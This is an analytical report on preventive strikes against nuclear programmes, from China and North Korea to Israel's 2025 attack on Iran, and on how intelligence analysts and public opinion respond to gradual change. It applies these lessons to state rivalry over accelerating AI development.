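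That August, American analysts concluded from satellite photographs that China was preparing a test site at Lop Nor that could be ready in about two months. They still thought a test unlikely before 1965, because they did not know that China already had enough material for a bomb. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one on 16 October.

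North Korea gave an even clearer warning in May 1994, when it started removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and the way North Korea removed them stopped inspectors from checking how much plutonium it had made earlier. The deadline for acting was a few months away, because North Korea could extract the plutonium and hide it once the rods had cooled.

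The Pentagon had a plan to destroy the site and expected it to work. But the attack could have started a war that planners thought would kill or wound tens of thousands of American troops and hundreds of thousands of South Koreans. The Clinton administration preferred sanctions. It was discussing reinforcements for South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter, visiting Pyongyang, obtained an offer from North Korea to freeze its programme. In a deal signed in October, North Korea agreed to the freeze in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

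The United States had a clearer trigger for an attack in 1994 than Israel had in 1981, yet only Israel attacked. The harm likely to follow from an attack seems to have mattered more than the clarity of the trigger.

### Which programmes states attack, and when

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Such cases were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. (Fox and colleagues reran the calculation on earlier violent conflict in 2020, using the original data and code, and got the same result. That confirms the arithmetic but not the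 choice of cases.)

The finding about retaliation can be reconciled with the North Korean case because Fuhrmann and Kreps included attacks that governments only considered. A government can plan an attack despite the danger of retaliation, then decide against it because of that danger. Hostility and autocracy change slowly, so they help predict which programmes a state might attack, but not in which year.

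*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state trying to build a bomb while another watches and sees only part of the programme. If they reach no deal, the watching state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. If the first state gets the bomb before that happens, the watching state never attacks, because the two can then always find a bargain that both prefer to war.

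A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows why a state might wait and then attack by mistake. Suppose the rival's bomb would do the state 100 units of harm, and an attack that ended the programme would do it 20. The state can wait a year. If no bomb has arrived by then, there is a 50 percent chance that the programme has stalled or a deal has ended it. If neither has happened, the state attacks. If the chance of a bomb during the year is *q*, the expected harm from waiting is 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 20 units from attacking immediately when *q* is above about 11 percent.

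Now suppose the state cannot tell whether the programme is advanced, with a 30 percent chance of producing a bomb that year, or at an early stage, with no chance. It does better to attack once it is more than 37 percent sure that the programme is advanced, so it may attack when the programme is probably still at an early stage. Bas and Coe find that such "mistaken" wars can also arise in their model.

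In this example, several small discoveries could together raise the state's estimate from 30 to 40 percent, and the last need not look more dramatic than the others.

Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most of what happened between states seeking a bomb and their potential attackers. They note that earlier studies had found otherwise. Both findings could be true if hostility determines which programmes a state fears and progress determines when it considers attacking.

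In later work, Bas and Coe argue that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building. The promise of two reactors to North Korea is consistent with this.

This evidence comes from a few cases, and only from programmes that somebody discovered. After the attack on Osirak, for example, Iraq secretly started enriching uranium, and outsiders learned the scale of that effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments also hide plans for attacks they never carry out. The known cases therefore probably make alarms look more reliable than they are.

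### Iran's gradual approach to a bomb

Iran is the nuclear case closest to continuous progress. A country can enrich uranium a little more each month, whereas a reactor either has fuel in it or does not. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. About 7 in 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Enrichment removes the other atoms, most of them in the early stages.

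| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Atoms removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural uranium) | 1,000 | |
| 4% (power plants) | 175 | 825 |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 35 | 140 |
| 60% (Iran's most enriched stock) | 12 | 23 |
| 90% (bombs) | 8 | 4 |

Real plants lose some uranium-235 during enrichment, and the work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed. Still, the table shows why uranium enriched to 60 percent is much closer to bomb material than it sounds.

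American officials used Iran's uranium stocks and centrifuges to estimate its breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) traces how this estimate changed. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent and kept the breakout time at a year or more. President Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By March 2022 an American official put the breakout time at as little as one week. In May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at "probably less than one week".

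The breakout time thus fell from a year to a week in less than three years, then hardly changed for another three because it was already close to zero. Iran's stock of enriched uranium continued to grow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, estimates that it includes 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, which uses a slightly lower figure, estimates that this material would be nearly enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

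Even with enough uranium, Iran would have had to convert it from gas to metal and build a working explosive device. American estimates of how long that would take ranged from several months to a year.

If Israel had been waiting for Iran to reach a particular breakout time, it would probably have attacked by 2022. By then Iran had also passed the limit Netanyahu set in 2012.

### How Israel chose June 2025

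Israel had military reasons for not attacking Iran's nuclear sites earlier. According to Israel Hayom's *The untold story of the Iran war* (2025), its armed forces trained for years for such an attack, but concluded that it would delay a bomb by only a few years and start a difficult war with Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon.

Both obstacles shrank in the autumn of 2024. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, and in October it destroyed much of Iran's air defence. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel was then confident it could destroy the nuclear facilities nearly at will, though Netanyahu at first held back. *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, a Washington Post investigation by Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet, found that he ordered preparations that autumn. By March 2025 senior officials were saying privately that Israel would strike by June at the latest, with or without American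 help. One reason was that they expected Iran to have rebuilt its air defences in the second half of the year.

Osirak became harder to attack as Iraq's nuclear programme progressed. In 2025, Israel had a deadline for attacking Iran because it worried about missiles that could shoot down its aircraft, not because of uranium. Israel had also smuggled drones and missile launchers into Iran, and the risk that Iran would find them influenced the exact date.

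Diplomacy delayed Israel's attack on Iran. According to Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran*, Israel nearly attacked in April and again in May. Trump had opened talks with Iran and set a 60-day limit. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, attributes the choice of 13 June to cooperation with Washington and notes that the limit had expired the day before. The United States and Iran had still planned to meet again on 15 June.

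The IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations on 12 June 2025, which gave Israel a public justification to cite. But the Israeli government had approved the attack three days earlier, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran’s Nuclear Project?* (2025). That article calls the apparent failure of diplomacy the "immediate trigger". The failure probably removed an obstacle rather than prompting the attack, since Israel had already been preparing for months.

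In March 2025, American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear bomb and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. They added that pressure on him to restart it had probably grown, CBS News reported. Israeli officials also acknowledged to an informed source that Khamenei had not given the order to build a bomb.

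In the summer of 2024, American and Israeli intelligence learned that Iranian scientists were returning to theoretical research relevant to weapons, but the two countries interpreted this differently. Jacob Nagel, an adviser to Netanyahu, told Shih and colleagues that there was never a "smoking gun", but that the scientists were working on subjects hard to explain as purely civilian. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli security official, called the dispute "hairsplitting", because the same research could mean that Iran had decided to build a bomb or that it wanted to be able to build one faster.

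Israel publicly presented the attack as a response to an emergency. Netanyahu (2025), in *Operation Rising Lion*, said that Iran had recently taken steps towards a weapon that it had never taken before. Meron, in *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that this was "the last window of opportunity". The Arms Control Association argues that Israel's choice of targets does not fit a response to an imminent bomb. The only nuclear site Israel attacked in the opening round was Natanz. It did not attack the buried plant at Fordow, which had made 166 of the 185 kilograms of 60 percent uranium that Iran produced in the latest quarter. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Israel lacked bombs that could destroy Fordow. The United States attacked that plant eight days later.

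A more persuasive explanation came from an Israeli official who asked what would happen if Iran rushed to build a bomb without Israel noticing. "There is no safety zone left," the official said. If a rival could finish a bomb after an alarm before a state had time to respond, a state that waited for the alarm would be too late. Accumulation alone would then give it a reason to attack.

How well this applied to Iran depends on which step Israel needed to stop. The Arms Control Association points out that inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants and would have noticed a rush to produce weapons-grade uranium. Iran would then have needed months to build a device, but it would probably have done so at secret sites, where the work would have been harder to detect and stop. Israel therefore had time before Iran could have a bomb, though perhaps much less time in which it could be confident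 of finding the right target.

### After the first attack

Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme varied widely. The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially said months, the Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country.

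On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Trump justified the attack by citing an "imminent threat". But Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wrote in testimony to the Senate that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the previous June. The US intelligence agencies' annual assessment said that Iran intended to try to recover. These statements can both be true, but they describe an intention more than a growing stockpile.

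The second war is weaker evidence about accumulation than the first, because Trump also called for regime change and Iran had recently killed thousands of protesters. In June 2026 Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and the conflict continues.

Outsiders now know less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before the bombing. In November 2026 the IAEA did not know exactly where an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan was, or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded that Iran readmit inspectors.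 Iran said in March that its enriched uranium was under rubble, but nobody has been able to verify the stock.

Iran's intentions may have changed. American agencies believe that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to a New York Times report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) discusses another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

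### Comparing nuclear programmes with AI

Israel's 2025 attack on Iran shows that a state can attack because of accumulation, without one clear event, but not that accumulation alone is enough. Israel had tolerated a breakout time of about a week for three years, and attacked only once Iran and its allies were weak. The two countries had also bombarded each other in 2024, so the attack did not break a long peace.

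A deadline for attacking an AI programme could also come from something other than AI progress. If China had secret access to an American laboratory's computers and expected a security upgrade to end that access, it would have a deadline for sabotage even if American AI had made no unusual progress that month. Israel had a similar deadline with its hidden drones.

Some nuclear milestones have rough counterparts in AI. Fuelling a reactor resembles copying a finished model to many sites, because afterwards an attack on one data centre can no longer eliminate the model. But fuelling a reactor takes visible preparation, while copying a model may take minutes. A nuclear test has no equally good counterpart, since no single demonstration would prove that a state had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

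Breakout time would be harder to calculate for AI than for nuclear weapons. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs and how enriched it must be, and until June 2025 inspectors weighed Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Nobody knows what level of AI, if any, would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, so two governments could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the danger was one year away or ten.

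The shrinking time for a response does also apply to AI, and it depends on how fast AI progresses rather than on whether it jumps. Suppose a state fears a level of AI that its rival would reach in twelve months at today's pace, and sabotage takes three months to prepare. The state can wait nine months for better evidence. If automated research makes progress ten times faster, the rival gets there in about five weeks, so the state would have had to start preparing before the acceleration began, even if progress stays smooth.

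The countries whose nuclear programmes Israel or the United States bombed had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so the better comparisons for an open attack are probably China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994. In both cases, American leaders had clear warnings but decided that the consequences of acting would be too severe. Covert sabotage would be less risky than an open attack.

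An attack on an AI programme could also make it harder to decide whether to attack again, as happened with Iran's nuclear programme. If China attacked, American laboratories would probably publish less and move their most advanced work somewhere harder to find, so China would have less evidence of how far they had recovered.

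## Why gradual change escapes intelligence analysts

A government cannot respond to a rival's progress until its analysts notice it. They may have plenty of information, but most of it arrives in small pieces, and people interpret each piece in light of what they already believe.

### Fitting new evidence to an old picture

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, wrote in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that people need very little information to form a first impression but a great deal to give it up. When reports arrive a few at a time, an analyst can usually fit each one into the existing view, and may never consider whether all of them together would overturn it. Heuer quotes an official review of why American analysts failed to foresee the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, which found that the analysts had been comparing each day's reports with those of the day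 before and producing assessments in "assembly line fashion".

The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar argument in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), but he did not think such analysts were simply irrational. Many reports are ambiguous or wrong, so someone who changed their mind over each one would never hold a view for long. Scientists also keep a good theory despite a few odd results.

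Heuer relies partly on an experiment that the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter published in 1964. They showed people photographs of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, that came slowly into focus. Some people started with a more blurred picture than others, but the focusing always stopped at the same point, before the picture was fully sharp. People who started with the lightest blur recognised more than half of the pictures, while those who started with the heaviest blur recognised less than a quarter.

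The second group had seen everything the first group saw and more, but the extra information hurt them, probably because they had guessed early and then had to abandon a wrong guess. Heuer concludes that an experienced analyst can miss something that a newcomer sees at once. Unlike people looking at slides, analysts can reread old reports and argue with colleagues, but this helps only if they take the time to do it.

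American analysts had about a year to notice the Iranian revolution. Protests began in January 1978 and grew over the following months, but in August a CIA assessment still concluded that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". By the autumn strikes were crippling the oil industry, and the shah fled in January 1979.

Jervis reviewed this failure for the CIA and later published his findings in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). The analysts had assumed that the shah would crack down hard if the protests became a serious threat, so they took his restraint as a sign that the threat was not serious. Each week without a crackdown seemed to confirm their view, and only the shah's collapse could clearly refute it. Jervis thought that better analysis would have made the CIA less confident, but he doubted that it could have predicted the revolution.

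Officials in Beijing could make the same mistake about AI by assuming that Washington would take over the American AI companies if superintelligence were close. As long as the companies stayed private, these officials would see each new model as just another commercial product.

### How long a faster trend takes to show

Even an open-minded analyst would need time to notice a change, because measurements are noisy. Suppose a rival releases one model a month, and its scores on some index have been rising by 14 points a year. Random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 2 points of the trend. An intelligence service knows this trend and raises an alarm when a score is too far above it. The table gives the month by which the service will probably have raised its first alarm.

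| What happens to the rival's progress | Alarm at 4 points above trend | Alarm at 2 points above trend |
|---|---|---|
| It doubles in speed | Month 3 | Month 2 |
| It speeds up by a quarter | Month 8 | Month 3 |
| Nothing | Month 31 | Month 5 |

With the stricter rule, the service notices a doubling within about three months but takes eight to notice the smaller change. Lowering the threshold cuts the eight months to three, but the service will then probably raise an alarm within five months even if nothing has happened. Officials who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one. A sudden jump of 10 points would almost certainly set off an alarm immediately under either rule.

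Smooth progress is therefore harder to notice than a large jump, but analysts can still detect it fairly soon if it is fast. The smaller acceleration takes longer to detect partly because it has less effect. It adds only 2.3 extra points in eight months, while the doubling adds 3.5 in three months. The delay matters most if the acceleration is self-reinforcing or if the government needs a long time to prepare a response.

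Analysts can also do better by looking at all the scores together, because comparing only the latest report with the previous one discards evidence. After eight months of the smaller acceleration, the latest score is on average only 1.2 standard deviations above the old trend, but the sum of the eight deviations is 1.9 standard deviations above what the old trend would give.

The analysts in the example get a new score every month, know the starting trend and have an index that measures what they are worried about. Analysts tracking AI cannot be sure of having any of these, so their task is harder.

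### What outsiders can see

A foreign service can track chip purchases, photograph data centres from space, and test the models that a company releases. It needs spies or a disclosure to learn about new algorithms and unreleased models. Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is a serious weakness in MAIM, because states that watch only chips, computing power and data centres can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing ahead, and respond with needless sabotage. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, which could let China reach superintelligence first.

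Arnold wants intelligence services to watch algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data as closely as they watch hardware. These are much harder to see than hardware, and a state that fears sabotage has good reason to mislead foreign spies about them. Spying on them may also raise tensions, because information about a rival's progress can help a state catch up.

Better methods can greatly increase what the same hardware can do. According to Epoch AI, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but some estimates could change by close to a factor of ten under different assumptions. If an intelligence service knows exactly how much compute a rival has, but not whether the rival's methods improve threefold or tenfold each year, then after two years its high estimate of what that compute can achieve would be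 about 11 times its low one.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best release and apparently cost much less. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. AI Frontiers quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". Arnold attributes the surprise largely to algorithms, which chip counts would not have revealed.

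But DeepSeek had not hidden much. It had previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published the model underlying R1, with a technical report on its methods and training costs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued soon afterwards that these costs were roughly what the existing trend would have led people to expect, and that the novelty was that a Chinese company had got there first. If Amodei was right, DeepSeek is a better example of Heuer's problem than of secrecy. (It is also possible that intelligence analysts saw it coming and officials did not listen.)

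Public benchmarks can also make AI look more capable than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from these benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolations implied that AI could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed, and 41 times as long as Google's. A foreign government that relied on the benchmarks might panic over abilities that the companies did not have.

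### Attacks without firm evidence

Poor information can cause a war even if neither side misreads the evidence. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled a state that can secretly invest in military power while an adversary watches for signs that it is doing so. If the adversary could see every investment, the threat of preventive war would deter the state from investing, and peace would hold. If the adversary might miss an investment, the state is tempted to arm in secret before the adversary can stop it. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

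Suppose a state loses 5 units by running a secret programme, gains 40 if the programme succeeds, and loses 60 if it is attacked, whether or not it has a programme. The adversary always attacks if it discovers a programme. If it never attacks otherwise, a 35 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter the state. But if the chance is only 20 percent, the programme is worth 15 units on average (0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 − 5), so the state goes ahead. To deter it, the adversary would have to attack with a probability of 75 percent even when it found nothing, and a state with no programme would face the same risk.

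Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had no active nuclear programme, but the Bush administration did not accept the lack of clear evidence as proof of that.

AI fits this model only partly. Companies would keep improving their AI systems for commercial reasons even if no government had decided to seek dominance, so there may be no secret decision for spies to discover or for threats to deter. But a government could decide to put most of its country's computing power into automated AI research. Under the model, a rival with little chance of detecting that decision might attack on suspicion.

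### Two measurements from inside the laboratories

In November 2026 METR published two estimates that depended on data AI companies normally keep private. For the first, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

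METR then compared the growth of Anthropic's scores before and after October 2025, using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and including unreleased models. It estimated that the scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

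Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the evidence Anthropic withheld from METR's published report included the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not see the full version.

The second estimate used OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the loss against the models' release dates and fitted two connected straight lines, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year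 afterwards, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI's models were not necessarily improving seven times as fast in every respect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. An analyst who watched only pretraining loss would have missed that improvement, while one who watched only capability scores could have missed the change in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two capability indices did not. To explain the gap between loss and capability, METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

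The loss data have other weaknesses. They come from a single set of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

### What a foreign service could have known

A foreign intelligence service that read only public documents would have had reason to suspect an acceleration at Anthropic well before November. After the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the model's published scores to estimate that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled nearly three times in two months. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's case for low risk overlooked the possibility that AI was already speeding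 up research substantially. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version expressed more doubt and called it plausible that the speed-up had already exceeded double.

But the public evidence allowed a more comfortable interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models ruled this out, but the shape of the change is still debatable. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted the data well.

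A forum comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) argues that nobody needed internal data to see Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025, because it is visible in the public index and resembles OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. Anthropic might have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This would alarm a rival much less than AI speeding up its own development, because the gains from catching up on one method eventually run out, while automated research could keep accelerating. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have measured the speed correctly and still misjudged the danger. To tell the two explanations apart, it would have needed the evidence that Anthropic redacted, or spies who could get it.

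In OpenAI's case, the data came out nine months after the estimated change in trend. Outsiders had some clues in the meantime. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that around March, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud as the product of two years of research. Outsiders also widely believed that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. A Chinese analyst could have inferred from these clues that pretraining was improving again, but not that loss was falling seven times as fast.

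A spy inside OpenAI might not have recognised the change in February either. Cotra and Denain could date it to February because they also had the results of later models, while the spy would have seen only one or two unusually good results that might have been a blip. But the spy would have seen each model before its release, and so could have recognised the new trend months before the public did.

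Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. Its analysis includes a model from November 2025, so it was completed at least 18 months after the change. People had noticed long before then that reasoning models were better than their predecessors, but outsiders needed more models and more time to measure how much the overall trend had changed.

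Companies may become more open. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss on 4 December, noting that laboratories rarely share such data. Pachocki acknowledges that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. On Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, publication could also make an attack on mere suspicion less likely. But a clearer picture can also frighten a rival, and a company could stop publishing when its results matter most.

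### Steady trends are easier to forecast

The argument so far may overstate how much sudden change helps analysts. A steady trend lets them estimate where a rival will be next year and gives their government time to prepare, whereas a jump is easy to notice afterwards but hard to predict. Someone who expected the top score on Epoch AI's index to keep rising by 14 points a year could have foreseen later progress without a shocking new model to alert them.

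METR forecast how long a task AI could complete by assuming that this length would double every seven months. The forecasts were fairly accurate at first, with errors that were small for most military planning. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, four leading models of 2025, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached the predicted lengths only one to three months early.

Still, all four models arrived earlier than the trend implied. Random errors should fall on both sides of the trend line, so a run of small errors in one direction may be the first sign that the trend is changing. An analyst could easily excuse each error on its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which will make such errors easier to dismiss.

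Heuer recommended that analysts write down in advance which observations would change their minds. An intelligence service could decide, for example, to reconsider its forecast if three models in a row exceed the trend. Unlike a red line, such a rule can stay secret and somewhat arbitrary, because the rival does not have to understand it. The rule would only trigger a review, but the government would still have to decide whether a rival's lead could become decisive.

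## Sudden events and public support for drastic action

A government may be unable to respond to a danger even after its analysts have recognised it. By August 1941 President Roosevelt saw Nazi Germany and Japan as serious threats, but the House of Representatives voted by a margin of only one to keep conscripts in the army. Four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the next day Congress declared war on Japan with one member voting against. The attack greatly expanded what the country would let Roosevelt do, although he learned little new from it about the danger.

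Gradual AI progress may never produce a sudden event that rallies the public behind drastic action. Whether this would hold a government back depends on how much it needs public support, and on whether many small warnings can build as much support as a single large one.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments neglect most of the problems they know about. For a major change, officials have to be paying attention to the problem, someone has to have a workable solution, and politicians need a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called the moment when all this comes together a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention moves on quickly, while a serious policy takes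 a long time to develop, so advocates prepare their solutions in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. (Kingdon studied how the American federal government makes policy, and Cairney and Zahariadis suggest that presidents may have a freer hand in foreign affairs.)

A crisis that opens a window is called a focusing event. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the term a stricter definition in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the standard. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal that harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time.

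A new AI model that is slightly better than the last one does not meet most of these criteria. In Kingdon's terms, it is closer to an indicator, a measurement that shows how a problem is changing, and indicators often do not get officials' attention on their own.

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the amount of damage did not determine how much changed after a disaster. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers used the attention to press for research and safer buildings. No comparable group did this after hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* spill covered Alaskan beaches in oil in 1989, and the next year Congress ended a long deadlock by passing an oil pollution law. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 did little visible damage, so the nuclear industry could say the safety systems had worked, while its opponents called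 the accident a narrow escape. DeLeo and colleagues add that school shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem.

COVID-19 is a useful test case for AI because it built up over weeks. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and American health officials knew of it before the public did. It still took over the agenda. They estimate that each additional 1.7 million cases worldwide was associated with almost 70 percent more entries about emerging diseases in the Congressional Record. (Under the usual interpretation for this kind of model, their coefficient implies a doubling.) Congress passed eleven related laws by the autumn of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package,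 but these dealt with the immediate damage and did little to prevent another pandemic.

DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the indicators worsened. Indicators that worsen fast enough, as they also did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, can force an issue onto the agenda much as a sudden disaster does.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Suppose 40 percent of the public would support some drastic action. A shocking event adds 30 points, and the extra support then halves every four months. Support stays above 50 percent for a little over six months, so a government that needs nine months to prepare loses majority support before it can act. If small events instead add 3 points each month, and their effects fade at the same rate, support first passes 50 percent at the fifth event and stays above it from the sixth for as long as the events continue.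 If the small events come every three months, support never gets past 48 percent.

Smooth progress could therefore build public support for action if it were fast enough. But people may also get used to small alarms, and if each monthly event then added only 1.5 points, support would never reach 50 percent.

### What earlier shocks allowed governments to do

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. American officials had expected a launch, and President Eisenhower did not think the satellite itself was dangerous. But anyone with a suitable radio could hear it passing overhead, and politicians and newspapers took it as proof that the Soviets were ahead. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and the research agency that became DARPA, and Congress had voted money for science education. The country responded by competing harder with the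 Soviet Union rather than attacking its rocket programme.

The missiles in Cuba brought the United States close to an attack, although Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much they changed the military balance. On the first day of the crisis Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in a recorded meeting, "I don't think there is a military problem here", and called the problem a domestic political one. Over the next decade the Soviet Union went from a few dozen long-range missiles on its own territory to about 1,500. This shifted the balance far more than the Cuban missiles could have, but it came less close to starting a war. The United States responded with more weapons of its own and then a treaty. The comparison is imperfect, since the missiles in Cuba were much easier to attack and Kennedy had publicly promised not to accept them.

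An event can also be used to justify action against someone who had nothing to do with it. Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 from Afghanistan, which the United States invaded within a month. In March 2003 the United States also invaded Iraq, an extreme case of Kingdon's waiting solution. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and on the afternoon of the attacks an aide to Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, noted Rumsfeld's interest in whether the evidence was good enough to hit Saddam at the same time.

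Public anger over the September 11 attacks only partly explains the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Gallup's polls, support for sending troops to remove Saddam rose from 52 percent in February 2001 to 74 percent that November, but it had fallen back to 53 percent by August 2002, two months before Congress authorised the war. The attacks may have mattered more because they made leaders less willing to live with a risk they had tolerated for a decade.

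A government that already wants to act may not need a very good occasion for it. In 1964 President Johnson's officials drafted a resolution authorising force in Southeast Asia, then held it back. That August the navy reported two North Vietnamese attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second almost certainly never happened, but Congress passed a resolution within days. The following February, after an attack on an American base at Pleiku, Johnson began bombing North Vietnam. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you missed one, another would come along.

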